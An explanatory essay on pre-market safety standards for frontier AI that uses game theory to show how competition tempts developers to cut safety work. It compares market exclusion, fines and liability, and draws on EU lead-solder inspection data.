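# Pre-market safety standards for AI and developers' incentives to comply

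## Why competition can make developers cut safety work

A pre-market safety standard is a requirement that a product, such as a medicine, an aircraft or a kitchen appliance, must meet before its maker may lawfully sell or release it. Standards for artificial intelligence (AI) would apply to developers, the companies that build AI systems and decide when to release them. They would matter most for frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. Whether a developer does the safety work depends partly on the law and partly on what it expects to lose if a rival skips the work and reaches customers first. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes the pressure from rivals as a game between two companies, in which both may end up less careful than either would like.

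### Three forms of pre-market standard

Pre-market standards differ in who decides whether a product passes. Under self-declaration, the maker decides. A company that sells kettles in the European Union checks its own product against the rules and signs a declaration before selling it. Under third-party certification, an outside body decides. A pacemaker cannot go on sale in the EU until a notified body, usually a private firm authorised by a government, has examined it. Under agency approval, the state decides, as when the US Food and Drug Administration reviews trial results before a new drug reaches pharmacies. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) calls agency approval "approval regulation" and gives the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft designs as another example.

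Liability applies after an AI system has harmed people, when a court orders its developer to compensate them. A fine after sale punishes a breach but does not by itself keep the product off the market, so a developer that expects to earn more than the fine may choose to pay it. A voluntary commitment is a developer's promise to meet a standard, and no law makes release conditional on keeping it.

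The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, found that most risk management initiatives were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices into legal requirements. Andrew Strait, who had recently left the UK's AI Security Institute, said in América TeVé's *Anthropic y OpenAI alertan sobre la seguridad de IA* that AI has no universal standards for safety testing, unlike restaurants, banks and airlines.

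### What safety work costs

Askell and colleagues define responsible development as work that reduces the risk of harm to a level most people would tolerate, with evidence for that estimate that people would also accept. A developer has to collect and curate data, test the system, study its likely social effects and sometimes do new research before it can show that the system is reliable. Responsible development can also limit what a company sells. A speed cap makes a self-driving car safer but slower, and a company that declines to build a certain kind of facial recognition system on civil-liberties grounds gives up the revenue.

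Safety work can also delay a developer's next model. In November 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, chief executive Dario Amodei said that the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard of safety and was not reacting to a particular incident. Anthropic also moved more than 100 staff to safety work, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. Amodei called the six-week delay substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

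Such a delay hurts a developer only if being early is an advantage, and economists have several reasons to think it can be. The first company to market may be able to patent its invention or keep it secret, and its customers may find it inconvenient to switch later. It can also hire scarce researchers and secure scarce hardware or data before its competitors do.

Askell and colleagues acknowledge, however, that being first may bring little advantage in AI. A company that enters second can learn from the leader's research, see what customers want and wait until the regulations are clearer. Some of the studies they cite conclude that late movers often do better. If the first-mover advantage in AI is weak or absent, speed is worth less and developers have less reason to skimp on safety. Askell and colleagues therefore analyze the more pessimistic scenarios, in which the advantage is at least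 moderate, without predicting that those scenarios will occur. Their argument also applies to a perpetual race, in which companies compete to stay ahead and none of them wins for good.

The commercial record of 2026 looks more like the perpetual race. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, summarising the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing, reported that more than 80 percent of the company's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. The article also noted that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had kept the lead among paid models for long, and that freely downloadable models trailed the closed ones by only about four months. This is poor evidence for a lasting first-mover advantage, but it does suggest that customers move quickly to new models, and a six-week delay is nearly a quarter of six months. The revenue figures don't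 show whether a late model loses those sales or only makes them later, which depends on how many customers switch to a rival in the meantime.

### Why buyers, courts and reputation may not repay caution

Companies ordinarily have a financial incentive to make their products safe. Buyers who know how safe a product is will pay less for a dangerous one or refuse to buy it. OpenAI's post *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) gives the example of a car without working brakes. A company that sells unsafe goods also risks lawsuits, stricter regulation and damage to its reputation.

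Competition can make developers cut safety work largely because buyers lack information about how safe AI systems are. An airline passenger cannot inspect the aircraft's software, and a company that licenses a large AI model is in much the same position. Waiting to see which systems fail is a bad way to judge their safety when a failure may be irreversible. Developers may not know how risky a system is either, because neural networks are hard to interpret and nobody can test every possible input. An overconfident developer will then spend too little on safety without intending to.

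Even well-informed buyers have little reason to pay to protect other people. Askell and colleagues cite a 2018 recall of over 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles with a possible brake fault, which endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the cars' buyers. Economists call such harm to outsiders a negative externality. Misuse of facial recognition is an AI example, because the people under surveillance are seldom the customers. Microsoft asked for regulation that would require every company to build safeguards, since a single company might spend more on them than it got back.

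Courts can make a developer pay for some of the harm its AI causes. Bengio and colleagues say it is unclear how much, because victims may struggle to trace an injury to a particular design choice, and because responsibility is spread across the model's developer, the firm that built an application on it, the organisation that deployed it and the user. A company also can't lose more than it is worth. If a company worth $10 billion causes a disaster that costs the public $500 billion, it loses at most $10 billion, so it has reason to give the worst outcomes too little weight.

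Reputation gives developers an incentive to manage safety risks. Anthropic's prospectus warned investors that failing to do so could damage the company's brand and business, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reported. But a serious accident at one developer would probably damage trust in the others too, so the careless company would bear only part of the loss. Better information might help. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that businesses would have a financial reason to prefer audited models if outside audits showed which models were safer and if businesses knew which of their own AI risks were uninsured. The paper also acknowledges that some developers may see a short-term gain in cutting corners, and that some do not depend on business customers.

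This argument assumes that companies care only about profit. Askell and colleagues say they do not believe this, but deliberately use it as a worst case, because managers and employees often care about the effects of their products, and such motives nearly always favour more safety work.

### How a race lowers safety

Suppose first that a developer is certain to be the only one to reach the market. It will spend on safety as long as pressure from buyers, courts and regulators makes each extra dollar worthwhile. That may be less than would be best for the public, but no competitor gives the developer a reason to spend even less.

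Now add a rival, and let each place in the ranking be worth more than the one below it. One developer moves money and staff from safety testing to faster development. Its expected place improves and the other's gets worse. The other can recover by making the same cut, after which the two stand roughly where they stood before, with riskier systems. Neither needs to observe what its competitor actually does, since a belief about it is enough. (OpenAI researchers set a model to work on a famous mathematical problem in 2026 after they saw online rumours that Anthropic had already solved it, according to Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*. The episode concerned prestige and not safety testing, but it illustrates how little information a race requires.)

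Developers face a collective action problem. They would all gain if they all complied with a reasonable safety standard, but each expects to do better by not complying. Some collective action problems can benefit the public, as when a price war lowers prices for customers. But when developers compete by cutting safety work, people outside the companies bear much of the harm.

Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but they do not race to the bottom in the same way. Askell and colleagues think this is most likely because regulation, liability and market pressure together have made safety failures expensive for the companies themselves. Drug companies still race, but the lowest safety level they reach is one that regulators and consumers generally accept. On this view, the danger in AI comes from competition where those outside constraints are weak.

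### The two-developer game

The game has two developers, and each either complies with a safety standard or does not. Four letters give the value of each outcome to a developer:

- a: both comply
- b: it complies and the rival does not
- c: it does not comply and the rival does
- d: neither complies

| | Rival complies | Rival does not comply |
|---|---|---|
| Developer complies | a, a | b, c |
| Developer does not comply | c, b | d, d |

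The first letter in each cell is the developer's payoff and the second is the rival's. In the original paper the letters name the cells of the table, so that for the second company b and c change places, and the two companies may value the same outcome differently. (One footnote in the paper also transposes b and c for the first company. The main text and the inequality there agree with the table above.)

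A developer usually has to choose before it knows what the rival will do. Let p be the probability it assigns to the rival's compliance. If it complies, it can expect a with probability p and b otherwise. If it does not, it can expect c with probability p and d otherwise. It does best by complying when

pa + (1−p)b > pc + (1−p)d

For illustration, suppose a = 8, b = 2, c = 7 and d = 4. A developer that thinks its rival has a 0.5 probability (p) of complying expects 5 from complying and 5.5 from not complying, so it cuts safety work. At p = 0.8, it expects 6.8 from complying and 6.4 from not complying, so it complies. The trust threshold is the lowest p at which a developer does best by complying. Here it is 2/3, where the two expected payoffs are equal. If c, the payoff for being the only one to cut corners, is 10 instead, not complying is better by 2 at every value of p, so even a developer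 certain that its rival will comply cuts safety work. Both developers then get 4, even though each would get 8 if both complied.

Exposure is a − b, the payoff a complying developer loses when its rival does not comply. Advantage is c − a, the payoff a developer gains by not complying when its rival complies. Exposure is 6 in both examples. Advantage is −1 in the first, where a developer that trusts its rival to comply has no reason not to comply itself, and 2 in the second.

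Askell and colleagues derive from the inequality five factors that make compliance more likely. OpenAI's post gave everyday illustrations of them.

| Factor | Change in the game | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | p rises | Developers disclose what they spend on safety |
| Shared upside | a rises | Early safety norms prevent failures and misuse |
| Low exposure | b rises | Companies report violations of the standard |
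| Low advantage | c falls | A non-standard USB connector fits few devices, so its maker gains little |
| Shared downside | d falls | After the Three Mile Island accident the US nuclear industry set up its own inspection body |

OpenAI also gave market-entry rules as an example of low exposure, because a company has little to lose from a competitor that cannot sell. The factors affect one another. A developer has more reason to trust a rival when it sees that the rival is less tempted to cut safety work, and it may stop complying simply because it sees trust collapse. Close competition strengthens the incentive to cut safety work, because saving a little time can then change who leads. The paper agrees on this with an earlier formal race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman.

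The table simplifies the problem, as Askell and colleagues acknowledge. Real companies can choose how much safety work to do, while those in the game must do all of it or none. A company may also fall short by mistake, and rivals may disagree about whether it has kept its word. Real companies deal with each other repeatedly, which gives each a reason to build trust and to fear retaliation, so a single-round game probably makes the problem look harder than it is. Askell and colleagues call it an open question whether AI development will produce a collective action problem at all.

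### What the evidence shows about AI developers

Seven years later, direct evidence is still limited. Bengio and colleagues write that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk "may face competitive disadvantages", and that a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. They describe an incentive but do not measure how much competition has reduced safety work.

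The closest thing to a direct test is a game with human players, reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). Participants took their opponent's earlier choices into account, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. The result supports the mechanism, but the players were people in an idealised race, without a company's board, lawyers or customers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that competition does not always reduce safety and that its effects need to be established in each setting.

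Experts are also divided. One comment in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, was that firms would release models even when they knew serious harm was probable, as car and chemical companies had done. Another was that developers want to avoid an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island and the backlash that would follow.

Company documents give more direct evidence of how a developer's leaders see this pressure. In its prospectus, quoted by Yeni Şafak, Anthropic warned that its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of rivals that accept no such limits. In the notation of the game, that is a warning that b is lower than a. The warning carries somewhat less weight because companies that go public routinely list every risk they can think of, as Jay Ritter, a specialist in stock market listings at the University of Florida,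 observed in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. It shows that Anthropic recognises its exposure, but not how large that exposure is or whether the company cut any safety work because of it.

Anthropic's next steps do not fit the simple game well. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the prospectus to mean that the company would slow down only if the whole industry did. About a month later, Anthropic delayed its next model on its own. Amodei wrote in an essay of "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, yet Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. Other news may have moved the price, so one day's trading is weak evidence, but investors did not obviously punish the delay. In the same essay, Amodei asked for mandatory testing of commercial models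 by government agencies or by organisations that they license. Anthropic may want such a rule because it expects to lose out to less careful rivals, or simply because it thinks those rivals are dangerous.

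## What a developer loses when a rival does not comply

Anthropic warned investors that less cautious rivals might improve their models faster. A developer can run every test in a standard and still lose customers because a rival ran none. A rule that keeps untested systems off the market can reduce that loss even if the rival never intends to comply.

### Exposure and advantage

Exposure (a − b) is how much a complying developer loses if its rival does not comply. Advantage (c − a) is how much a developer gains by not complying when its rival does.

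A developer with no temptation to cheat may still cut safety work purely out of fear that its rival will not comply. The developer in the earlier example, with an exposure of 6 and an advantage of −1, is in this position.

A little algebra shows how exposure enters the decision. The expected payoff from complying, pa + (1−p)b, is the same as

a − (1−p)(a − b)

A developer that complies receives a if its rival also complies and b if the rival does not. Its exposure is the difference, a − b. Its expected payoff is a minus its exposure multiplied by the chance that the rival does not comply. With a = 6, b = 0 and a 0.5 chance that the rival complies, the expected payoff is 3. If b were 5 instead, exposure would fall from 6 to 1 and the expected payoff would rise to 5.5, even though the developer's estimate of the rival's compliance had not changed.

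Askell and colleagues use "exposure" to cover both the size of a loss and its likelihood, so a company can have low exposure because the loss would be small or because it is unlikely. Here, exposure means only the size of the loss and p is its likelihood, because a fine and a ban on sale affect the two differently.

Exposure is a good guide to the incentive to comply only when a stays fixed, as it does in the examples that follow. For instance, if a new standard makes customers trust AI more, a might rise from 6 to 8 while b stays at 0. Exposure would then also rise from 6 to 8, even though complying has become more attractive.

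### The argument from market entry

OpenAI made the case for entry rules in a few lines of its 2019 post. Where a company must meet a standard to enter a market, it argued, "companies have little to lose if others don't meet those standards". Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. A developer may sell a system only if the system meets the standard.
2. A rival whose system does not meet the standard therefore cannot sell it.
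3. A rival that cannot sell takes no customers from developers that comply.
4. Complying is therefore less risky than it would be without the rule.

The argument's main attraction is that it does not depend on trust. Several of OpenAI's other suggestions, such as disclosing safety spending and working together on safety benchmarks, aim to convince a developer that its rival will act responsibly. If exposure is zero, the developer expects a payoff of *a* from complying, whatever it believes about the rival. This holds even if the rival still wants to build a reckless system and does so, as long as it cannot sell it.

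Step 2 is the weak one because it concerns what reaches customers, and the law in step 1 can forbid a sale without preventing it. Step 2 holds only to the extent that someone finds non-compliant systems and stops them in time. Step 3 also needs qualifying, since a rival barred from one market may still sell in another or use its system inside the company.

Step 4 is only about the risk of complying, and low risk does not guarantee that complying is profitable. If meeting a standard cost more than the whole market was worth, no developer would sell, so none would have any exposure.

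Other ways to lower exposure that OpenAI listed are reporting violations and publishing evidence about the dangers of systems that don't meet the standard. A report protects the complying developer only if a regulator acts on it, and evidence of danger only if customers turn away from the rival. Askell and colleagues likewise count customers who pay more for safe products as a source of low exposure, because those customers stay with the careful company. Buyers' choices could in principle substitute for an entry rule if buyers could tell which systems were safe.

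The paper by Askell and colleagues lists government regulation under low advantage and shared downside, not low exposure, on the grounds that a regulator either removes the option of skimping on safety or makes skimping expensive. This reasoning concerns the company that breaks the rule, and the market-entry argument in the post adds the effect on a company that complies.

### A worked example

In an invented example, two developers each get 6 if both comply. If only one complies, it gets 0 and its rival, which reaches customers first, gets 7. If neither complies, each gets 2, because accidents and public distrust shrink the market for both. So a = 6, b = 0, c = 7 and d = 2, and exposure is 6.

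Now a regulator begins to exclude non-compliant systems. The exclusion probability, e, is the chance that the regulator keeps such a system off the market or removes it before it earns anything. An excluded developer gets −1 because it spent money on a system it cannot sell. A compliant developer gets 6 if the regulator excludes its rival, the same as if the rival had complied. A non-compliant developer gets 7 if it escapes exclusion but its rival does not.

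Each payoff is then an average over what the regulator might do:

- b = 6e + 0(1−e) = 6e
- c = 7(1−e) − e = 7 − 8e
- d = 2(1−e)² + 7e(1−e) − e = 2 + 2e − 5e²

The formula for d has three parts, one for each possible outcome when both developers break the rule: both escape, only the rival is caught, or the developer itself is caught. It assumes that catching one developer does not change the regulator's chance of catching the other. The payoff a stays at 6, assuming the regulator never excludes a compliant system by mistake.

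Exposure is a − b, which is now 6 − 6e.

| Exclusion probability (e) | b | c | d | Exposure (6 − 6e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 7 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 5.4 | 2.2 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 1.75 | 3 |
| 1 | 6 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Weak enforcement leaves most of the loss in place. A regulator that stops one non-compliant system in five reduces the complying developer's exposure only from 6 to 4.8. It also makes cheating slightly more profitable when every developer cheats, raising d from 2 to 2.2, because a cheat that isn't caught will sometimes have the market to itself. At higher values of e, the growing chance of being caught outweighs this effect. How high e must be before a developer does best by complying also depends on c, d and p.

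The timing of enforcement matters as much as its probability. If the regulator always catches the rival, but only after the rival has made half its potential sales, the complying developer ends up with roughly 3. Its exposure is also 3, even though removal was certain. This is why e counts only systems that earn nothing. Anthropic's latest quarterly revenue came mostly from models less than six months old, so an order issued after six months could come too late to stop a rival from collecting much of what its model will earn.

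The example cautiously assumes that the complying developer gets only 6 when its rival drops out. In practice it might pick up the rival's customers and get 8 or 9. Then b would exceed a, exposure would be negative, and the developer would be better off if its rival broke the rule and the regulator caught it.

### Fines and liability compared with exclusion

A fine lowers the payoff of the developer that breaks the rule. If every non-compliant developer in the example pays a fine of 5, c falls from 7 to 2 and d falls from 2 to −3. A developer that complies while its rival does not still gets 0, because the rival is still selling and the fine goes to the state. The complying developer's exposure therefore remains 6.

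At these payoffs, each developer does better by complying whatever the other does. If both recognise this, exposure no longer matters, because the fine leads the rival to comply. As p rises towards 1, (1−p) shrinks, and so does the complying developer's expected loss.

But a fine will not deter every rival. One may expect to escape detection, and another may have no assets within the regulator's reach. A third may value the lead at 20 and so willingly pay the fine of 5. Against any of them the complying developer gets 0, and it would still get 0 if the fine were ten times as large and the rival chose to pay. Exclusion does not depend on the rival's motives, because it keeps the rival out of the market however highly the rival values being there.

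Liability does not change b either, for the same reason. Damages compensate people injured by a system, and a competitor that has only lost customers is not usually one of them.

Liability also does little to reduce c when the harm is greater than the developer's assets. Suppose a non-compliant system has a 10 percent chance of causing harm worth 100. A developer that had to pay in full would expect to lose 10, so c would fall from 7 to −3. A developer worth only 5 can lose at most 5, so it expects to lose 0.5, and c falls only to 6.5, which is still more than the 6 it would get by complying. Askell and colleagues add that a large enough harm could also exceed what an insurer can cover.

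| Instrument | b | c | d | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7 | 2 | 6 |
| Certain fine of 5 | 0 | 2 | −3 | 6 |
| Liability, with expected damages of 0.5 | 0 | 6.5 | 1.5 | 6 |
| Certain exclusion | 6 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The difference between a fine and exclusion is less clear in practice. A fine large enough to bankrupt a company, or to make it withdraw its product, eventually excludes it from the market. A legislature could also give part of the fine to the developers that complied, which would raise b directly. However, fines are not usually that large, and compliant developers do not usually receive a share of them.

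Askell and colleagues say there is some debate among economists about how far to combine liability with safety regulation, citing work by Steven Shavell from 1984. But they think measures before release might work better than liability if a developer made a sudden leap that put it years ahead of everyone else. Their reason is that a court can collect damages only if the accident is not catastrophic and the legal system can still enforce its judgments against the company.

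### Harm from a rival's accident

A developer may lose sales to a rival that does not comply, and an accident by that rival could also reduce customers' trust in the developer and lead legislators to impose harsh rules on the whole industry. Conversely, OpenAI said that the whole aviation sector benefits commercially because governments watch safety closely and investigate every incident in detail.

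This part of a developer's exposure depends heavily on what it believes. Askell and colleagues point out that a cautious company, which thinks AI systems are dangerous, expects more harm when an incautious one gets ahead. Two developers with identical products and customers can therefore have quite different exposure. Askell and colleagues read the race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman as showing that hostility between companies has a similar effect, because losing is worse when the winner is an enemy.

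An entry rule reduces accident harm only by preventing the rival's release. Suppose that, of the 6 units of exposure in the example, 4 are lost sales and 2 are expected harm from an accident. If every accident would happen after release, a rule that is certain to keep the rival out removes all 6. If half the accident risk arises earlier, while the rival is testing the system or using it in-house, the rule removes 5 and leaves 1 unit of expected accident harm.

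A system can also meet the standard and still be dangerous. OpenAI's post describes a hypothetical company that sells drone software. The software fails rarely enough to satisfy the regulator, but the company knows that a feature meant to explain the software's decisions gives misleading explanations. The regulator lacks the expertise to notice, other companies do the same, and the problem stays hidden until there is a catastrophe. An entry rule would not have kept the product out, because it met the criteria. A competitor that spent money on accurate explanations would still have lost sales to it and then shared in the backlash. Excluding non-compliant products protects a developer only from rivals that skip safety work the standard covers, and leaves it as exposed as before to rivals that skip any other safety work.

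### The example of lead in electronics

OpenAI illustrated its argument with European limits on lead. Electronics makers traditionally joined components with lead solder and had to switch to lead-free solder to sell in the EU. OpenAI reasoned that if one manufacturer kept using lead, it would do little to undermine the others' efforts, because they would lose nothing from its failure to comply.

The European Union's *Directive 2011/65/EU* (2011), usually called RoHS, for the restriction of hazardous substances, now sets the limits. It replaced an earlier directive whose limits date from July 2006. Besides lead, it restricts cadmium, mercury, hexavalent chromium, two groups of flame retardants and four chemicals that soften plastic. The limits apply to each uniform material in a product, not to the whole product, so a maker cannot get a leaded solder joint under the limit by putting it in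 a heavy toaster. They apply when a product first goes on the EU market, whether it is sold or given away.

The European Commission can exempt a use of a restricted substance if replacing the substance is technically impracticable, the substitute is unreliable, or the substitute would probably do more harm than good. An exemption normally lasts up to five years, or seven for some categories of equipment, and the Commission can renew it. It covers a use of the substance rather than a particular company, so two makers of the same component can both rely on it and neither gains an advantage over the other.

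Products must comply with RoHS before they are sold, but manufacturers declare their own compliance and no public official checks it beforehand. The manufacturer compiles technical documents, signs the declaration and puts the CE mark on the product. Importers must make sure the manufacturer has done this, and distributors must check for the mark. National authorities must presume that a product with the mark complies unless they have evidence that it does not. They look for such evidence through market surveillance, which largely means buying products already on sale and testing them.

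### What inspectors found

The most direct test of OpenAI's example is a joint campaign by authorities in 13 countries, which bought cheap gadgets between July and September 2025. The European Commission's *Electronic products tested for hazardous substances* reports that half of the 173 products exceeded the legal limits. They included fans, torches, toasters and hair dryers, and cost 10 euros on average. The failure rate was 71 percent for products bought online (49 of 69) and 36 percent for products from physical shops (37 of 104). The campaign's final report, JACOP's *Nevarne snovi v pripomočkih*, attributes 82 of the 86 failures at least partly to lead or cadmium. The laboratory found these metals most often in solder, the component OpenAI had used in its example.

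Sweden regularly inspects home electronics and has found much the same. The Swedish Chemicals Agency's *Inspection of Home Electronics 2025* (2026) reports that 63 of 209 products contained too much of a prohibited substance, which was lead in 59 of them. Of the products that broke the RoHS limits, 83 percent carried the CE mark. The agency's full report, *Tillsyn av hemelektronik 2025* (Kemikalieinspektionen, 2026), puts the failure rate over the previous four years at between 35 and 48 percent, depending on the kind of product. The testing company SGS reported that 66 of 177 products failed in the previous round, and that 91 percent of the non-compliant ones had the mark.

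| Inspection | Products tested | Over the limits | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint campaign 2025, online (European Commission) | 69 | 49 | 71% |
| Joint campaign 2025, shops (European Commission) | 104 | 37 | 36% |
| Sweden 2025 (Swedish Chemicals Agency) | 209 | 63 | 30% |
| Sweden, previous inspection (SGS) | 177 | 66 | 37% |

The Swedish rows also count breaches of two other chemicals laws, and part of the 2025 Swedish sample appears to belong to the joint campaign, so one cannot simply add the rows together.

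The joint campaign only tested products priced up to 25 euros, and the Swedish agency says it looks where it expects to find problems, so the figures don't mean that half of all electronics sold in Europe are illegal. The European Chemicals Agency's *REF-10 project report on integrated chemical compliance of products* (2023) covers an earlier, broader project, in which inspectors in 26 countries checked 2,407 products in 2022. Overall, 18 percent broke the rules, but among electrical products the figure was 52 percent. This was not a representative sample either, because each authority could choose what to test.

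A failure rate is not enough to calculate the exclusion probability either. If makers offer 100 compliant torches and 100 non-compliant ones and nobody stops any, half the torches on sale are illegal and e is 0. If makers instead try to sell 1,000 non-compliant torches alongside the 100 compliant ones and customs officers stop 900, half of those on sale are still illegal, but e is 0.9. The inspections do show that e is below 1 for cheap electronics, and that many non-compliant products get through.

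According to JACOP's *Les gadgets ménagers courants contiennent-ils des substances dangereuses?* (2026), the authorities withdrew 70 products from the market or banned them from sale. In Sweden, according to SGS's *Kemi publishes annual report on toxic hazards in household tech* (2026), most companies voluntarily stopped selling the offending products, and the inspection led to 17 reports of suspected environmental crime and 14 penalty decisions. But the inspectors had bought these products from ordinary sellers, so they were already earning money. Removing them did not recover the sales already lost by a competitor that had paid for lead-free solder.

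How many sales a compliant seller lost is unknown. None of the inspections measured sales, or whether buyers of an illegal 10-euro torch would otherwise have bought a legal one. The Commission evidently thinks some would have. Vanessa Capurso, a policy officer there, said the campaigns protect businesses from "competitors who try to circumvent EU rules", and such protection matters only if those businesses risk losing sales.

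OpenAI's example probably works better for established manufacturers than for sellers of cheap imports. In the ECHA project, 9 percent of the products checked at manufacturers broke the rules, compared with 26 percent at importers and 23 percent at online marketplaces. Among products from within the European Economic Area, 8 percent broke the rules, compared with 21 percent of those from outside it. These rates cover toys, clothing and glue as well as electronics, so they are only suggestive, but they fit the idea that the rule binds companies that inspectors can find and that have something to lose. Online sellers are harder to reach, and JACOP's final report says that the daily volume of low-value parcels entering the EU limits how feasible systematic checks are.

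RoHS may also have succeeded for a reason unrelated to exclusion. Product Compliance Institute's *EU* (2023) reports that the Commission's own review credited the directive with a crucial role in reducing hazardous substances, but noted trouble with enforcement, especially online. If lead-free solder costs a large manufacturer very little once it has converted its factories, a rival that keeps using lead gains very little over it. In the notation of the game, b would be close to a even when e is low. The inspection figures do not distinguish this explanation from OpenAI's. The difference matters a good deal for AI, because weeks or months of safety testing could leave a developer much further behind a rival that skipped it.

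Regulators would notice a new frontier model more easily than a new garden light, because few companies can build such a model, whereas the Swedish agency inspected 127 companies in a single project. Testing the model would be much harder than testing the light. A Swedish inspector can point an X-ray instrument at a solder joint to see which elements are on its surface, and a laboratory can then measure the lead exactly. OpenAI cautioned that conventional regulation may work less well for AI because the technology changes quickly and regulators know far less about a system than its developer does.

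## When compliance is stable

Every developer may comply with a standard even if the regulator would miss some non-compliant systems. A developer complies if breaking the standard would leave it worse off, which depends on the exclusion probability and on what it expects its rivals to do. A standard is stable if no developer would gain by breaking it while the others comply.

### Two tests

The matching test compares complying with not complying when the rival complies. A developer passes if a ≥ c, meaning its advantage is zero or negative. The standard is stable if both developers pass.

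The holdout test is the same comparison for the case where the rival does not comply, and a developer passes it if b ≥ d. A developer that passes both tests complies whatever it expects its rival to do.

With an exclusion probability of e, the payoffs in the worked example were a = 6, b = 6e, c = 7 − 8e and d = 2 + 2e − 5e². A developer passes the matching test when

6 ≥ 7 − 8e, which means e ≥ 0.125

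and the holdout test when

6e ≥ 2 + 2e − 5e², which means e ≥ 0.35, approximately

Neither developer complies if e is below 0.125, and both comply if it is above 0.35. Between these values, each developer does best by doing what its rival does, so the outcome is stable whether both comply or neither does.

Trust decides which of the two occurs. A developer that complies gains a − c if its rival also complies, and loses d − b if the rival does not. The expected gain and the expected loss balance at the trust threshold:

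p = (d − b) / ((a − c) + (d − b))

| Exclusion probability (e) | a − c | b − d | Stable outcomes | Trust threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.2 | −1.55 | Neither complies | None is high enough |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | −1 | Both comply, or neither | 62.5% |
| 0.3 | 1.4 | −0.35 | Both comply, or neither | 20% |
| 0.4 | 2.2 | 0.4 | Both comply | 0% |

Raising enforcement, e, from 0.2 to 0.3 cuts the trust a developer needs by more than two thirds. But at 0.3, an industry in which nobody complies can stay that way, even though every developer would be better off if all complied. To change this, a regulator must either convince developers that their rivals are about to comply or raise e above 0.35. Once they all comply, e can fall back to 0.2, and none will have a reason to stop as long as they keep trusting each other. In this example, establishing a standard takes stricter enforcement than maintaining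 it.

The same tests apply to a fine. The expected fine, f, is the amount multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. Without exclusion, c becomes 7 − f and d becomes 2 − f, while a stays at 6 and b at 0. A developer passes the matching test if f ≥ 1 and the holdout test if f ≥ 2. If one breach in ten leads to a fine, the fine must be at least 20 for f to reach 2. Fines can therefore make a standard stable, though a complying developer still loses 6 if a rival breaks the rule.

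Askell and colleagues note that greater trust reduces the incentive to comply in anti-coordination games, where a developer complies only if it expects its rival not to. This is the case when a = 6, b = 3, c = 7 and d = 2, because the developer then passes the holdout test but fails the matching test.

### What moves the thresholds

Changing one assumption at a time in the worked example shows how much the required exclusion probability depends on the cost of compliance and the value of the lead.

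| Change to the example | Matching test passes from | Holdout test passes from |
|---|---|---|
| None | e = 0.125 | e = 0.35 |
| Compliance costs 1 less | e = 0 | e = 0.20 |
| Compliance costs 1 more | e = 0.25 | e = 0.47 |
| Sole non-complier gets 10, not 7 | e = 0.36 | e = 0.44 |
| Sole non-complier gets 20, not 7 | e = 0.67 | e = 0.67 |

If compliance costs little enough, the standard is stable without enforcement. Lead-free solder may be an example. At the other extreme, a developer that values being ahead of its rivals at 20 will break the rule unless the regulator stops about two in three non-compliant systems. Trust no longer matters to this developer, because it passes both tests at the same level of enforcement.

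Trust is harder to achieve with more rivals because the developer must be surer of each one. In the first example of the game, which had one rival, the trust threshold was two thirds. Suppose there are instead four rivals who decide independently, and a single careless one does as much damage as the lone rival did. The developer then needs a two-thirds chance that all four will comply, so it must be about 90 percent sure of each.

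Repeated play can make a standard stable without a regulator, because developers that release one model after another can punish a breach. Take the worked example with e = 0, and suppose each developer complies until its rival breaks the rule, then never complies again. A breach earns 7 once and 2 in every later round, compared with 6 in every round for compliance. If a payoff in the next round is worth w times as much as the same payoff now, compliance is at least as good when

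6 ≥ 7(1 − w) + 2w, which means w ≥ 0.2

So a developer has reason to comply if it gives its next release at least a fifth of the weight of its current one. This is a low threshold, but it assumes that rivals always notice a breach. If they notice it with probability m in each round, the condition becomes w ≥ 1/(1 + 4m). The minimum w is then 0.5 if they notice one breach in four, and about 0.71 if they notice one in ten.

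Rivals may also see a breach where there was none. If one release in ten wrongly looks like a breach, a rival that never forgives will abandon the standard after ten releases on average. Askell and colleagues recommend some forgiveness for this reason. They also warn that very fast progress would make the race more like a single round, since a developer that gets far enough ahead has little to fear from retaliation.

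### Hostility, close rivals and information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models developers who can choose any amount of safety work instead of all or none. In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, which is its capability minus its safety level, wins. The winning team's system works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

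A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own system works, 1 − h if a rival's system works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here h is hostility, which the paper calls enmity and writes as e. At h = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at h = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, not even its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth h times the safety level more than letting a rival win. It also makes disaster more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. These effects balance when

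safety = μ / (hn)

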